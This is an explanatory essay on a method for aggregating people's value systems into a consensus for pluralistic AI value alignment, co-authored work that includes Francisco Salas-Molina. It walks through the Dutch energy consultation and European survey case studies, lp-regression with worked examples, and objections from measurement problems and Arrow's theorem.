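# Francisco Salas-Molina and the aggregation of value systems: the method, its place in pluralistic value alignment, and the objections to it

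## Who did this work and where it belongs in pluralistic value alignment

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with human values. Most research on it assumes one set of values to align with, whether a single person's or a whole society's. Yet an AI system often serves many people who disagree about what matters, such as the residents affected by a water policy or the members of a hospital team. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) propose computing the single value system closest to everyone's, which an AI system or a policymaker can then work from. They call the result a consensus value system, although nobody needs to have agreed to it. Francisco Salas-Molina, who studies decision methods at the Universitat Politècnica de València, is one of the paper's eight authors.

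This literature takes its statement of the problem, called pluralistic value alignment, from a 2020 article by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Gabriel writes that an aligned agent does "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or ...". But he follows the political philosopher John Rawls in holding that people can have reasonable beliefs about value that still conflict. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) take from the same article the further point that a value word such as "respect" is a placeholder, which different people fill in differently. Two people may therefore agree that safety comes first but disagree about what is safe.

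### What a value system contains

A value, in this work, is an abstract standard that people use to judge actions, such as safety or cooperation. Earlier AI research usually represented a person's value system as a ranking of such standards and nothing more. Lera-Leri and colleagues regard a bare ranking as too thin to guide a decision, partly because it shifts with the situation: someone who normally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Their definition has four parts:

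- a set of values relevant to the decision;
- a set of alternatives to choose among;
- the person's value interpretation, meaning how far each alternative promotes or demotes each value;
- the person's value preferences, meaning which values matter more, as a ranking or as graded comparisons between pairs.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related definition and illustrates it with four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. The values are power, tradition and safety. Each friend scores both alternatives on every value from 1 to 7, then divides a total weight of 1 among the values. The second friend thinks he drives badly, so on safety he gives the private car a 3 and car sharing a 5, and he gives safety a weight of 0.6. Multiplying his scores by his weights and adding the results gives 4.4 for car sharing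 and 3.6 for the private car. He therefore favours car sharing, even though a private car would give him more power over where he goes.

The first friend gives the private car a 7 for safety and puts a weight of only 0.2 on that value. So these two disagree about both how safe the car is and how much safety should count. A vote on the values alone would capture only the second disagreement. The 2024 method merges both the interpretations and the preferences. It assumes that everyone shares the same list of values and the same list of alternatives.

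### Who did what

The computation at the centre of the 2024 paper appeared two years earlier, in a paper Salas-Molina did not co-write. Roger Lera-Leri, Filippo Bistaffa, Marc Serramia, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Rodriguez-Aguilar presented it in 2022 at AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting software agents. Lopez-Sanchez worked at the University of Barcelona and the other four at IIIA-CSIC, the artificial intelligence institute of Spain's national research council. They showed that finding a consensus value system is a case of lp-regression, the standard problem of finding the point with the smallest total distance to the data. A number p sets how heavily large disagreements count. Lera-Leri and colleagues tried the method on the European Values Study, a large repeated survey.

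Four of those five authors also wrote the 2024 paper in *Knowledge-Based Systems*, joined by Salas-Molina and by Enrico Liscio, Catholijn Jonker and Pradeep Murukannaiah of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). The new material includes a fuller definition of a value system and a second case study, on a Dutch energy consultation. The paper's contribution statement credits Salas-Molina with review and editing and with methodology, a credit given to seven of the eight authors. It credits Lera-Leri, Liscio and Bistaffa with conceptualisation, and Rodriguez-Aguilar with formal analysis. The author list is alphabetical after the first two names, so Salas-Molina's last place doesn't indicate seniority or a larger share of the work. The method is joint work, so it would be wrong to call it "Salas-Molina's" or to treat criticism of it as criticism of him alone.

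Salas-Molina's field is multi-criteria decision research, which studies how to choose when goals conflict. He belongs to the department of economics and social sciences on the university's Alcoi campus, not to IIIA-CSIC. *Francisco Salas-Molina*, his author page in the economics research database RePEc, lists nineteen journal articles. Ten are on cash management, which concerns how much money a firm should keep in hand and how much it should put into short-term investments. Cost was the usual measure in that field, and much of his work adds risk as a second goal. Rodriguez-Aguilar co-wrote eleven of the nineteen articles, and their joint papers go back to 2016. RiuNet, the university's repository, also names Rodriguez-Aguilar in its record of Salas-Molina's 2018 doctoral thesis on cash management (*Salas Molina, Francisco*).

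*Shared value economics* (Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa, 2020) is the paper closest to the value work. It takes Michael Porter and Mark Kramer's management idea that a company can become more competitive while improving conditions in the communities around it, and rebuilds it on three axioms: shared value comes from a coalition, the coalition pursues at least one economic and one social goal, and the theory is consistent in both logic and application. Where the goals conflict, it looks for the feasible outcome closest to an ideal one, using a family of distances whose parameter runs from 1, for the greatest total achievement, to infinity, for the best balance.

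That parameter works much like p in the value papers, but the record does not show that Salas-Molina supplied the idea. The 2022 paper took its distance function from the social choice work of Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero. The 2024 paper traces the function further back, in part to P. L. Yu, who also helped originate the compromise technique used in 2020. Salas-Molina most plausibly brought long experience with this kind of distance. He has applied it to choices where the probabilities are unknown and to the ranking of imprecise numbers, and in 2023 he published a consensus method that combines several ethical principles, again with Bistaffa and Rodriguez-Aguilar.

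### The three steps of value inference

People's value systems must be known before they can be merged. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), from the Delft and Barcelona groups, describe the whole process in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, a paper Salas-Molina did not co-write. They call the process value inference and divide it into three steps. Identification determines which values are relevant to the decision. Estimation determines how each person interprets and prioritises those values, based on what the person does and the reasons they give. Aggregation combines the individual results into a value system for the group.

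Liscio and colleagues give the example of an invented citizen, Amber, who joins an online discussion of COVID-19 rules. The software's estimate of her value system differs greatly from the aggregate for society. Perhaps the list of values left out something she cares about, the software misinterpreted her behaviour, or she disputes that she is so far from everyone else. The analyst would have to revisit a different step in each case. Liscio and colleagues want an AI agent to ask Amber herself about these possibilities, because people are often unaware of their own priorities until they think about a concrete case. The 2024 method has no such feedback loop and goes in one direction, from survey answers to a consensus.

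The Delft group worked on estimating values, and IIIA-CSIC supplied the aggregation. Liscio's published diagram of his doctoral research at Delft shows papers on identifying and estimating values, and marks the aggregation paper as a collaboration. For the Dutch case study, the estimates came from Siebert and colleagues' method, which uses citizens' choices and written reasons. The designers of the consultation, who belonged to neither group, had already drawn up the list of values from what participants wrote.

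### Other ways of dealing with plural values

Language-model researchers start from the same disagreement among people but have different goals. Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish three. Suppose residents ask a model whether their town should build a wind farm. A model with *Overton pluralism* would present the range of reasonable answers. One with *steerable pluralism* would answer faithfully from a particular point of view, such as a conservationist's, when told to. One with *distributional pluralism* would, over many runs, give each answer in the same proportion as the townspeople do. None of these goals requires a consensus. The lp-regression method, applied to the same town, would return one set of priorities and one judgement of how far the wind farm promotes or demotes each value. A developer could in principle steer a model towards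 that result, but Lera-Leri and colleagues did not attempt it.

Work from 2026 has mostly refined these aims and the tests for them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a group of community-specific models and another model to summarise their outputs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers commonly assess distributional pluralism by comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (October 2026) cautions that a model whose answers change when it is assigned a perspective may still misrepresent that perspective, and that the human distribution a model should match is itself an estimate. The second caution also applies to lp-regression,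 which treats each person's estimated value system as exact.

A separate line of research concerns human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of tuning a language model, people judge the model's outputs and developers train a scoring function on the judgements. This is already a form of aggregation, because it combines different people's judgements into one score. Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) for using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the work since then, covers proofs that alignment methods violate desirable properties of aggregation under certain conditions.

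This kind of training uses opinions about outputs and leaves the values behind them implicit. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) points out that it may build in a consensus value system anyway. The paper also reports that, in one domain, models reached similar accuracy in their decisions even though they followed a target organisation's decision process to very different degrees. Looking only at outputs can therefore hide which values a model is applying. This seems to be the best argument for the explicit approach. A consensus value system is a short table of numbers, and a citizen can look up where safety stands in it. However, someone must first choose the values and estimate everybody's position on them.

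Producing the table also takes more than an ordinary voting rule, because interpretations of values must be merged as well as rankings, and the result has to be useful in an actual decision. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) observe in *Finding our common moral values* that the existing rules for combining rankings would be enough if values were merely options to rank. They criticise the 2022 paper, which Serramia co-wrote, for not studying the method's formal properties. They also describe the method as the only one of its kind so far, which is nearly right, though other researchers have used TOPSIS, a multi-criteria ranking technique, to reach agreed value systems.

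Some developers ask the public for rules instead of values. In the best-known case, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public contributed to the written principles on which the AI company Anthropic trained a model. Developers can apply such a principle directly to a model's answers, whereas someone still has to work out what a weight of 0.6 on safety implies. But a list of principles might not record how much each person cares about each one.

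The methods most similar to the consensus method also represent values explicitly, but they don't seek a single consensus. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) learn value systems from people's choices between pairs of options. Their algorithm, tested on real data about train journeys, sorts people into groups and gives each group its own priorities. They score the result on how well each group's priorities fit its members' choices and on how distinct the groups are. They assume, however, that everyone in a society shares one understanding of what each value means, whereas the 2024 paper allows people to differ on this. They also object that aggregation methods require people to put a number on how every possible decision bears on every value. The methods do need those numbers, but in the Dutch case the researchers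 inferred them instead of asking participants. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and derives value systems from observed behaviour and demonstrations, on the grounds that value surveys need too much human moderation to work at scale.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because they ran their method on the same consultation and the same European survey. They also work at the Universitat Politècnica de València, but Salas-Molina is not among them. In their method, each person has a limit on how far they will move from their own value system, and people form groups within which one value system is acceptable to every member. They report substantially higher individual utilities than with the alternatives. Some of that gain is expected, because several agreements can always fit a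 divided population at least as well as one. A city that must adopt a single energy policy would still have to choose among the groups. Lera-Leri and colleagues had listed a community-based version as future work.

The researchers have demonstrated the consensus method only on survey data. They merged the estimated value systems of 795 participants in the Dutch consultation, and those of 34 European countries on just two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They did not build an AI system that follows the resulting consensus, so their experiments do not show whether the people the consensus is meant to represent would find such a system better aligned.

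## Estimating each person's values, and whether values can be measured

The first step of value inference is to find the relevant values, and it could start from an existing list. One of the most influential lists, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, contains values such as power, security and self-direction, which may be too general for a concrete decision. In *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah expect that people deciding on energy policy will find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction.

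Axies, their method for finding such context-specific values, starts from a collection of written opinions. A few annotators each read opinions one at a time and write down the values behind them. Software picks the next opinion that is least like those already read, so that the annotators soon see the full range of views. It then shows them the two most similar values on their lists, and they discuss whether to merge the pair. They repeat this until they have one list.

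In a test on opinions about COVID-19 rules and the energy transition, different groups of annotators arrived at consistent lists of values. Crowd workers who labelled texts used the Axies values more often than Schwartz's, and agreed with one another more when using them. Liscio and colleagues did not compare annotators using Axies with annotators working without it. The annotators in the Dutch case study worked in a similar way, but without Axies.

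### The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

Súdwest-Fryslân is a municipality in the Dutch province of Friesland. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in a consultation on its future energy policy. It was a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), an online consultation in which citizens divide points among policy options and give their reasons. The organisers had developed six options with a panel of 45 citizens. Each participant had 100 points to divide, and the averages were as follows:

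- the municipality takes the lead and unburdens residents (29 points);
- residents do it themselves (22);
- the market decides (9);
- large-scale generation in a small number of places (15);
- a focus on storage, making the area "the battery of the Netherlands" (13);
- becoming a major energy supplier for the country (5).

Spruit and Mouter (2020), in *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, explain that these options were meant to draw out reactions and were not actual plans. Participants could write a reason for each option they gave points to, and 876 people wrote a total of 3,229 reasons.

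Four annotators marked the words in these reasons that indicated a value, and agreed on a list of 18 values. The Delft researchers kept the five with more than 250 mentions each: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They left out fair distribution, with 185 mentions, and equality, with 113, although the two combined would have passed 250. Spruit and Mouter found fairness much more prominent in participants' concerns, where 14% of those who noted a concern raised it. The estimation used only the reasons for giving points, so everyone's estimated value system omitted fairness, even though it clearly mattered to many residents.

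Recruitment may have affected the results too. Participants the organisers drew at random gave slightly fewer points to "residents do it themselves" than those who joined on their own initiative. Self-determination may therefore matter somewhat less to the population as a whole than to the participants.

### From points and reasons to a ranking

Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, turn each participant's points and reasons into a ranking of the five values. They begin with a value-option matrix, which has a row for each value and a column for each option. A cell contains 1 if at least 20 reasons, from all participants together, mention that value in support of that option, and 0 otherwise. Everyone starts with the same matrix, and the method then adjusts it for each person. A value's score is the sum of the points the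 person gave to the options marked 1 in its row. The table shows this calculation for a participant who gives the options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points.

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Few large sites | Storage | National supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points given | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
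| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Nature and landscape, for example, scores 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it comes first or joint first however a participant divides their points, and points alone can't produce a fully individual ranking here.

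The written reasons have to show which values guided a person's choices. Siebert and colleagues follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. A value that guided someone's choice should therefore appear in their explanation. Where points and reasons conflict, the method gives priority to the reasons.

The method first handles conflicting reasons. Suppose the participant in the table supports "municipality leads" by mentioning leadership, and "residents do it themselves" by mentioning self-determination. The matrix marks both values as relevant to both options, so one reason implies that leadership matters more and the other implies that self-determination does. The method deletes the 1 for self-determination under "municipality leads" and the 1 for leadership under "residents do it themselves". Both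 values then score 40.

The next correction concerns conflicts between reasons and points. If a person mentions one value in support of an option, but the current ranking puts an unmentioned value above it, the method sets the unmentioned value to 0 for that option. If the same participant had written only one reason, mentioning leadership in support of "municipality leads", cost-effectiveness would fall to 70 points and nature and landscape to 60. Leadership would stay at 80 but rise from joint third to joint first. As Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the correction, it also sets the mentioned value to 1 if it was 0, but the algorithm that Siebert and colleagues published only sets unmentioned values to 0.

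Finally, the method breaks ties. In the table, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If one of the participant's reasons mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, cooperation moves ahead. Without the two corrections, this gives the order cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, cooperation, leadership, self-determination. If the reasons mention both values or neither, the tie remains.

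### How well the estimates match human judgement

Siebert and colleagues compared the rankings with the judgements of two evaluators who knew the consultation but had not been told how the method worked. The evaluators read a participant's points and reasons, then judged which of two values mattered more to that person. Of their 1,047 answers, 281 were "I do not know". They agreed on 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons that both judged. Their kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247.

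On the comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched them 3.31 times as well as a ranking based on points alone. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), an extended version published in a journal in 2025, gives a lower figure of 2.64. Counting how often a person mentioned each value did nearly as well as the full method.

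The reasons clearly add information, but points alone were a weak baseline because they always ranked cost-effectiveness first. The evaluators also read the same reasons that the method uses, and nobody asked the participants themselves. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that the method's rankings match informed outsiders' readings of people's explanations much more closely than rankings from points alone do.

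For larger consultations, software would have to label the reasons. Liscio and colleagues trained a Dutch language model to do this, and it reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 means no missed or false labels. They then compared the rankings based on its labels with those based on human labels. On their distance measure, reversing the order of one pair of values counts as 2 and reversing the whole ranking counts as 20. The average distance was 1.88, or roughly one reversed pair per person. They also simulated asking participants to correct the labels, starting with those whose points and reasons conflicted most, but this worked no better than choosing participants at random.

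The model had only about 125 million parameters, so its score is weak evidence of what current language models could do. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) tried to use the way individuals label texts for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic to predict how they interpret values. They found individual variation that a predictor would need to account for, but their experiment was small and they call for larger ones. There is still little evidence that such tools can recover a particular person's values as that person would recognise them.

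### Reading a country's values from survey answers

The other case study uses the European Values Study (EVS), which has no written reasons to work from. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat each country as an individual with two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They estimate its value preferences from a single question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. The share of citizens who call religion important becomes the country's degree of preference for religiosity over permissiveness, which is 0.94 for Georgia and 0.22 for Czechia. The remainder, 0.06 for Georgia and 0.78 for Czechia, becomes the degree of preference for permissiveness over religiosity.

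The value interpretations come from two more questions: whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and whether divorce can be justified. The answers of citizens who find religion important become the country's interpretation of religiosity, on a scale from −1 (the action demotes the value) to 1 (the action promotes it). Everyone else's answers become the country's interpretation of permissiveness.

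| Country | Preference for religiosity | Religiosity: same-sex parents | Religiosity: divorce | Permissiveness: same-sex parents | Permissiveness: divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 0.94 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| Czechia | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Denmark | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

This coding assumes that people who don't find religion important prefer permissiveness, although the question doesn't mention permissiveness, and that nobody is both devout and permissive. It also treats the share of people who find religion important as a measure of how strongly they prefer it to permissiveness. The 0.94 means that nearly all Georgians find religion important, not that they care about it far more than about permissiveness.

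The most doubtful assumption is that a group's opinions show what a value means. Permissiveness in Georgia is coded as strongly opposed to same-sex parenthood because the small non-religious minority there answered that way. Religiosity in Denmark is coded as promoting divorce. The Georgian result is even odder because Lera-Leri and colleagues say they chose permissiveness for its connection with sexual freedom. They present the case as a simplified illustration, not an analysis of European values.

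One advantage of the European coding is that it allows negative numbers. The Dutch matrix records only whether a value supports an option, so it doesn't capture the judgement of a resident who gives an option no points because it would ruin the landscape.

### The measurement objection

A critic could accept all this and still doubt that values can be measured well enough to calculate with. This objection has four parts, some of which have better replies than others.

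People's stated reasons may not reveal their priorities. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral choices rest on intuition rather than deliberation. If so, a written reason may be an afterthought. The Dutch data give some cause for concern, because the rankings from a person's points and from their reasons are on average 8.0 apart on the distance scale above. Some of this distance reflects ties in the rankings of people who wrote little. Averaged over all participants, leadership ranks first by reasons and last by points.

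Liscio and colleagues reply that they are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. They treat valuing as a deliberative process because they want to support public participation and make it legitimate. This seems a good answer for a municipality, which has to justify its policy with considerations that residents have put forward. It is less convincing for an AI system meant to act on what people care about, whether or not they wrote it down. Liscio (2023) accepts that computation alone cannot infer values. The obvious next test would be to show participants their estimated rankings and let them object, in the spirit of the Amber example.

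Scores also depend on the units. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, illustrates this with a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. The faster route scores −1.8 for efficiency, measured in time, and −2.0 for sustainability, measured in fuel. The slower route scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted double, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the slower route scores higher. If the fuel unit were twice as large, the fuel scores would halve, the totals would be −4.6 and −4.8, and the faster route would score higher, even though the driver's priorities were the same.

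The cut-offs in the Dutch method have a similar effect. Only 17 reasons mention cooperation in support of "few large sites", and the method requires 20. With a cut-off of 15, cooperation would score 100 in the worked example and tie for first place. The matrix in the 2022 paper has a 1 in the cell for cooperation and "few large sites", apparently by mistake, and the extended version corrects it.

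The best reply is to ask people for comparisons instead of numbers, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, because people can judge that one option serves a value better than another without using a unit. Their algorithm still converts the comparisons into scores, but they can check those scores against people's stated preferences. For the Dutch data, an analyst could manage this problem by recomputing the rankings with several cut-offs and relying only on the parts that stay the same.

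A harder problem arises when two people mean opposite things by the same value. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give the example of security, which many people associate with gun control and others with being able to defend themselves with a gun. If one person scores gun ownership at 1 for security and another at −1, the midpoint is 0, a judgement neither of them holds. In a milder case from the Dutch consultation, Spruit and Mouter report that participants who wanted the municipality to lead sometimes meant that it should facilitate, sometimes control and sometimes compel. The annotators labelled all of these as leadership.

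Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest three remedies: group people with similar interpretations and compute a consensus for each group, split the value into "personal security" and "public security", or have people deliberate first. Splitting seems the most practical, and it fits the Delft group's preference for specific values. But each narrower value would have fewer mentions, and with a cut-off of 250 some would drop out of the analysis. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how many of people's comparisons a single shared interpretation can reproduce. An analyst could check this beforehand, and a low result would be a reason not to merge the interpretations.

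Even when people agree on meanings and units, one person's numbers may not be comparable with another's. A resident who would live beside a wind farm and one who would hardly notice it both have 100 points to divide, so a score of 90 for nature and landscape shows how a person divided their points, not how much they care. Rankings have the same limitation, because the gap between first and second place may be huge for one person and trivial for another. Differences in meaning make comparison harder still, and Abia Alonso and colleagues note that people's preferences are not directly comparable when they interpret values in their own way.

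The best reply is that equal budgets are meant to give everyone the same influence, as one vote per person does in an election, rather than to measure how strongly people feel. On this view, treating people's values as comparable is a decision about fairness, not a finding about their minds. This is enough to defend a consensus value system as a compromise between stated positions, but not to show that it maximises total welfare, which is how Lera-Leri and colleagues describe the utilitarian version. Adding up welfare requires amounts that mean the same thing for everyone.

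## Computing a consensus, and what Arrow's theorem rules out

Once researchers have estimated each person's value system, they can look for the one that lies closest to all of them. For this they need a measure of distance. González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, derived several ethical principles from a single distance function, and Lera-Leri and colleagues adopt it. For rankings of values it reads:

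`U_p = ( Σ_i Σ_j w_i × |R_i(j) − R_S(j)|^p )^(1/p)`

- R_i(j) is the position of value j in person i's ranking, where 1 is the top.
- R_S(j) is the consensus position of value j, which the method has to find.
- w_i is the influence of person i.
- p is the ethical principle, a number from 1 upwards.
- The two Σ signs add up the results over all people i and all values j.

The consensus is the set of positions that minimizes U_p. The expression between the bars is the residual, the gap between one person's entry and the consensus entry. A gap of 3 counts three times as much as a gap of 1 when p = 1, and nine times as much when p = 2. As p approaches infinity, only the largest gap matters and the weights w_i stop having any effect.

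Suppose five people with equal influence put a value in positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

| p | Consensus position | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (the median) | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.4 (the mean) | 6.4 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| infinity | 3 (midway between 1 and 5) | 7 | 13 | 2 |

If the last person moved from 5 to 4, the median would stay at 2, the mean would fall to 2.2 and the midpoint to 2.5. The higher p is, the more one outlying person can shift the result.

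Lera-Leri and colleagues find the consensus for any p by putting everyone's entries in one long list and solving an lp-regression in which the consensus is the unknown. Linear programming solves it when p is 1 or infinity, and a weighted average solves it when p is 2. For other values, an algorithm solves a series of weighted least-squares problems.

They run this procedure separately on the interpretations and on the preferences, so a gap in interpretation counts the same whether or not the person cares about the value. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this by dividing each gap by 1 minus the person's weight on the value, then squaring the result. Two of their four friends give the private car a 3 for safety, but one puts a weight of 0.6 on safety and the other 0.3. A group score of 5 would give the first friend a penalty of 25 and the second a penalty of about 8.

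### The consensus of 795 residents

In the Dutch case, everyone had equal influence. Lera-Leri and colleagues treated two values as tied if their consensus positions differed by no more than 0.05.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
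| 5 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first place at p = 1. Cost-effectiveness leads alone from p = 2 to p = 10, and all five values tie at p = infinity. As p rises, the positions move towards 3, the middle of the ranking, because in so large a group almost every value comes first for somebody and last for somebody else. Cost-effectiveness may owe part of its lead to its six links in the starting matrix.

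The interpretations were less informative. At p = 2, each entry in the consensus matrix is the share of participants whose own matrix links the corresponding value and option. The strongest links are leadership with "municipality leads" (45.2%), self-determination with "residents do it themselves" (39.6%), and nature and landscape with "few large sites" (34.9%). No other link exceeds 17.7%.

At p = 1, every entry in the matrix is 0. Participants' entries are all 0 or 1, so the median is 1 only where a majority made the link, and no link has a majority. A link made by 45.2% of participants and one made by 0.4% both come out as 0. At p = infinity, every entry is 0.5, because one participant with a 1 and one with a 0 are enough to put the midpoint there. Neither matrix shows how people interpret the values. All six options would get the same score whatever priorities a decision-maker combined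 with either matrix.

Even a zero in one person's matrix is hard to interpret. None of the six starting links for cost-effectiveness appears in more than 13.4% of the matrices that Lera-Leri and colleagues merged. These matrices seem to record mainly the links that people wrote down, so a zero may mean that someone didn't mention a link, not that they would deny it.

Raising p reduces the largest residual, or gap between a person and the consensus, but increases the average one. For the rankings, the largest gap falls from 3.0 at p = 1 to 2.0 at p = infinity, while the average gap rises by up to 8%. The resulting ranking takes more account of the minority but puts no value above any other. For the interpretations, the largest gap falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the average gap rises from under 0.1 to 0.5.

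### Whom the egalitarian setting protects

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = infinity egalitarian and connect it with Rawls's concern for the worst-off member of society. However, their formula minimises the largest gap on any single entry, not the total loss of the worst-off person. Suppose three people judge three possible links between values and options, and each accepts a different one, so that their entries are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The consensus at p = infinity is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which leaves everyone 0.5 away on each entry and 1.5 away in total. All three would be better off by total distance with (0, 0, 0), which is only 1 away from each of them.

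In the Dutch data the difference is larger. A matrix with 0.5 in all 30 cells is a total distance of 15 from every participant's matrix. The average participant has just under three links, so their distance from a matrix of zeros would be just under 3.

A truly Rawlsian rule would add up each person's gaps and then minimise the largest total. Abia Alonso and colleagues define the distance person by person in this way. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024) use both versions in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*. They define the Rawlsian principle by the largest single gap, but their model for computing it adds up each person's gaps. The two versions agree at p = 1 if the distance between two value systems is the sum of their gaps, so this criticism applies only to higher values of p.

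### Arrow's theorem

Lera-Leri and colleagues chose their distance function partly because earlier research had studied its neutrality, monotonicity and anonymity. They don't discuss independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that causes the trouble in the best-known result in social choice theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more items can meet all of the following conditions, given here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*:

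- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule can handle any coherent rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no one person's strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ordering of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two.

Arrow also required the result to be an ordering, without cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement Social Ordering. Here, the items being ordered are values.

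At p = 2, the method averages rank positions, which orders values in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an item more points the higher each voter ranks it. The average fails the independence condition. In the table below, three people keep the ranking A, B, C, and two others change where they rank C.

| Ranking of the other two people | Average position of A | Average position of B | Average position of C | Winner |
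|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | B |
| B, A, C | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | A |

Nobody changed their order of A and B, yet the group's order reversed.

Changing p doesn't solve this. If everyone ranks A above B, the consensus does too, whatever p is. The consensus positions always form an order, and with equal weights nobody is a dictator. Arrow's theorem then implies that the method violates independence at every p when there are three or more values to rank.

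This matters for the list of values, from which the Dutch researchers omitted fairness. Suppose they had added it as a sixth value without anyone reordering the other five. At p = 2, nature and landscape is 0.39 of a position behind cost-effectiveness. Each person who ranked fairness below nature and above cost-effectiveness would move cost-effectiveness down one position relative to nature, so at least 39% of participants would have to do so to close the gap. The top of the ranking is therefore fairly secure. Leadership, cooperation and self-determination are within 0.01 of one another, and about 5% of participants could be enough to break that tie.

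Comparing values in pairs preserves independence. In the 2022 version of the method by Lera-Leri and colleagues, each person's preferences form a table, where an entry of 1 means that they prefer A to B, 0 means that they prefer B to A, and 0.5 means that they are indifferent. The method merges the tables entry by entry, so the group's comparison of A and B depends only on how each person compares those two. But the merged preferences can form a cycle. If three people have the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The consensus entry for each of these comparisons is 1 at p = 1 and 0.67 at p = 2, so in both cases the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has no top value. At p = infinity the cycle disappears, but only because an entry becomes 0.5 whenever two people have opposite preferences.

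An analyst can rule out cycles by requiring the consensus to be a complete ranking. Salas-Molina and colleagues allow for such constraints but note that the resulting consensus may be further from people's views. Requiring a complete ranking also makes the entries depend on one another, so independence is lost again.

The European case involves only two values, so there is only one comparison to make. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it, but the case also can't show how the pairwise version would behave with more values.

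### When values have to support a decision

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, extended Arrow's theorem to debates in which each argument appeals to a value. In their example, a city is considering a ban on diesel cars. The argument that artisans can't afford new cars appeals to social fairness, and it attacks the argument for the ban, which appeals to environmental responsibility. Someone who ranks the environment above fairness disregards the attack.

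A group could merge its members' judgements about which attacks succeed. Lisowski and colleagues prove that if the merging rule is unanimous, independent and non-dictatorial, the result will sometimes fit no ranking of values. The group could merge the rankings instead, but several rankings may explain the same judgements. Under any unanimous, non-dictatorial rule for three or more values, the outcome can depend on which of these rankings the analyst assumes. The outcome could depend on such assumptions in the Dutch case too, where researchers inferred people's rankings. The difficulty disappears when there are only two values.

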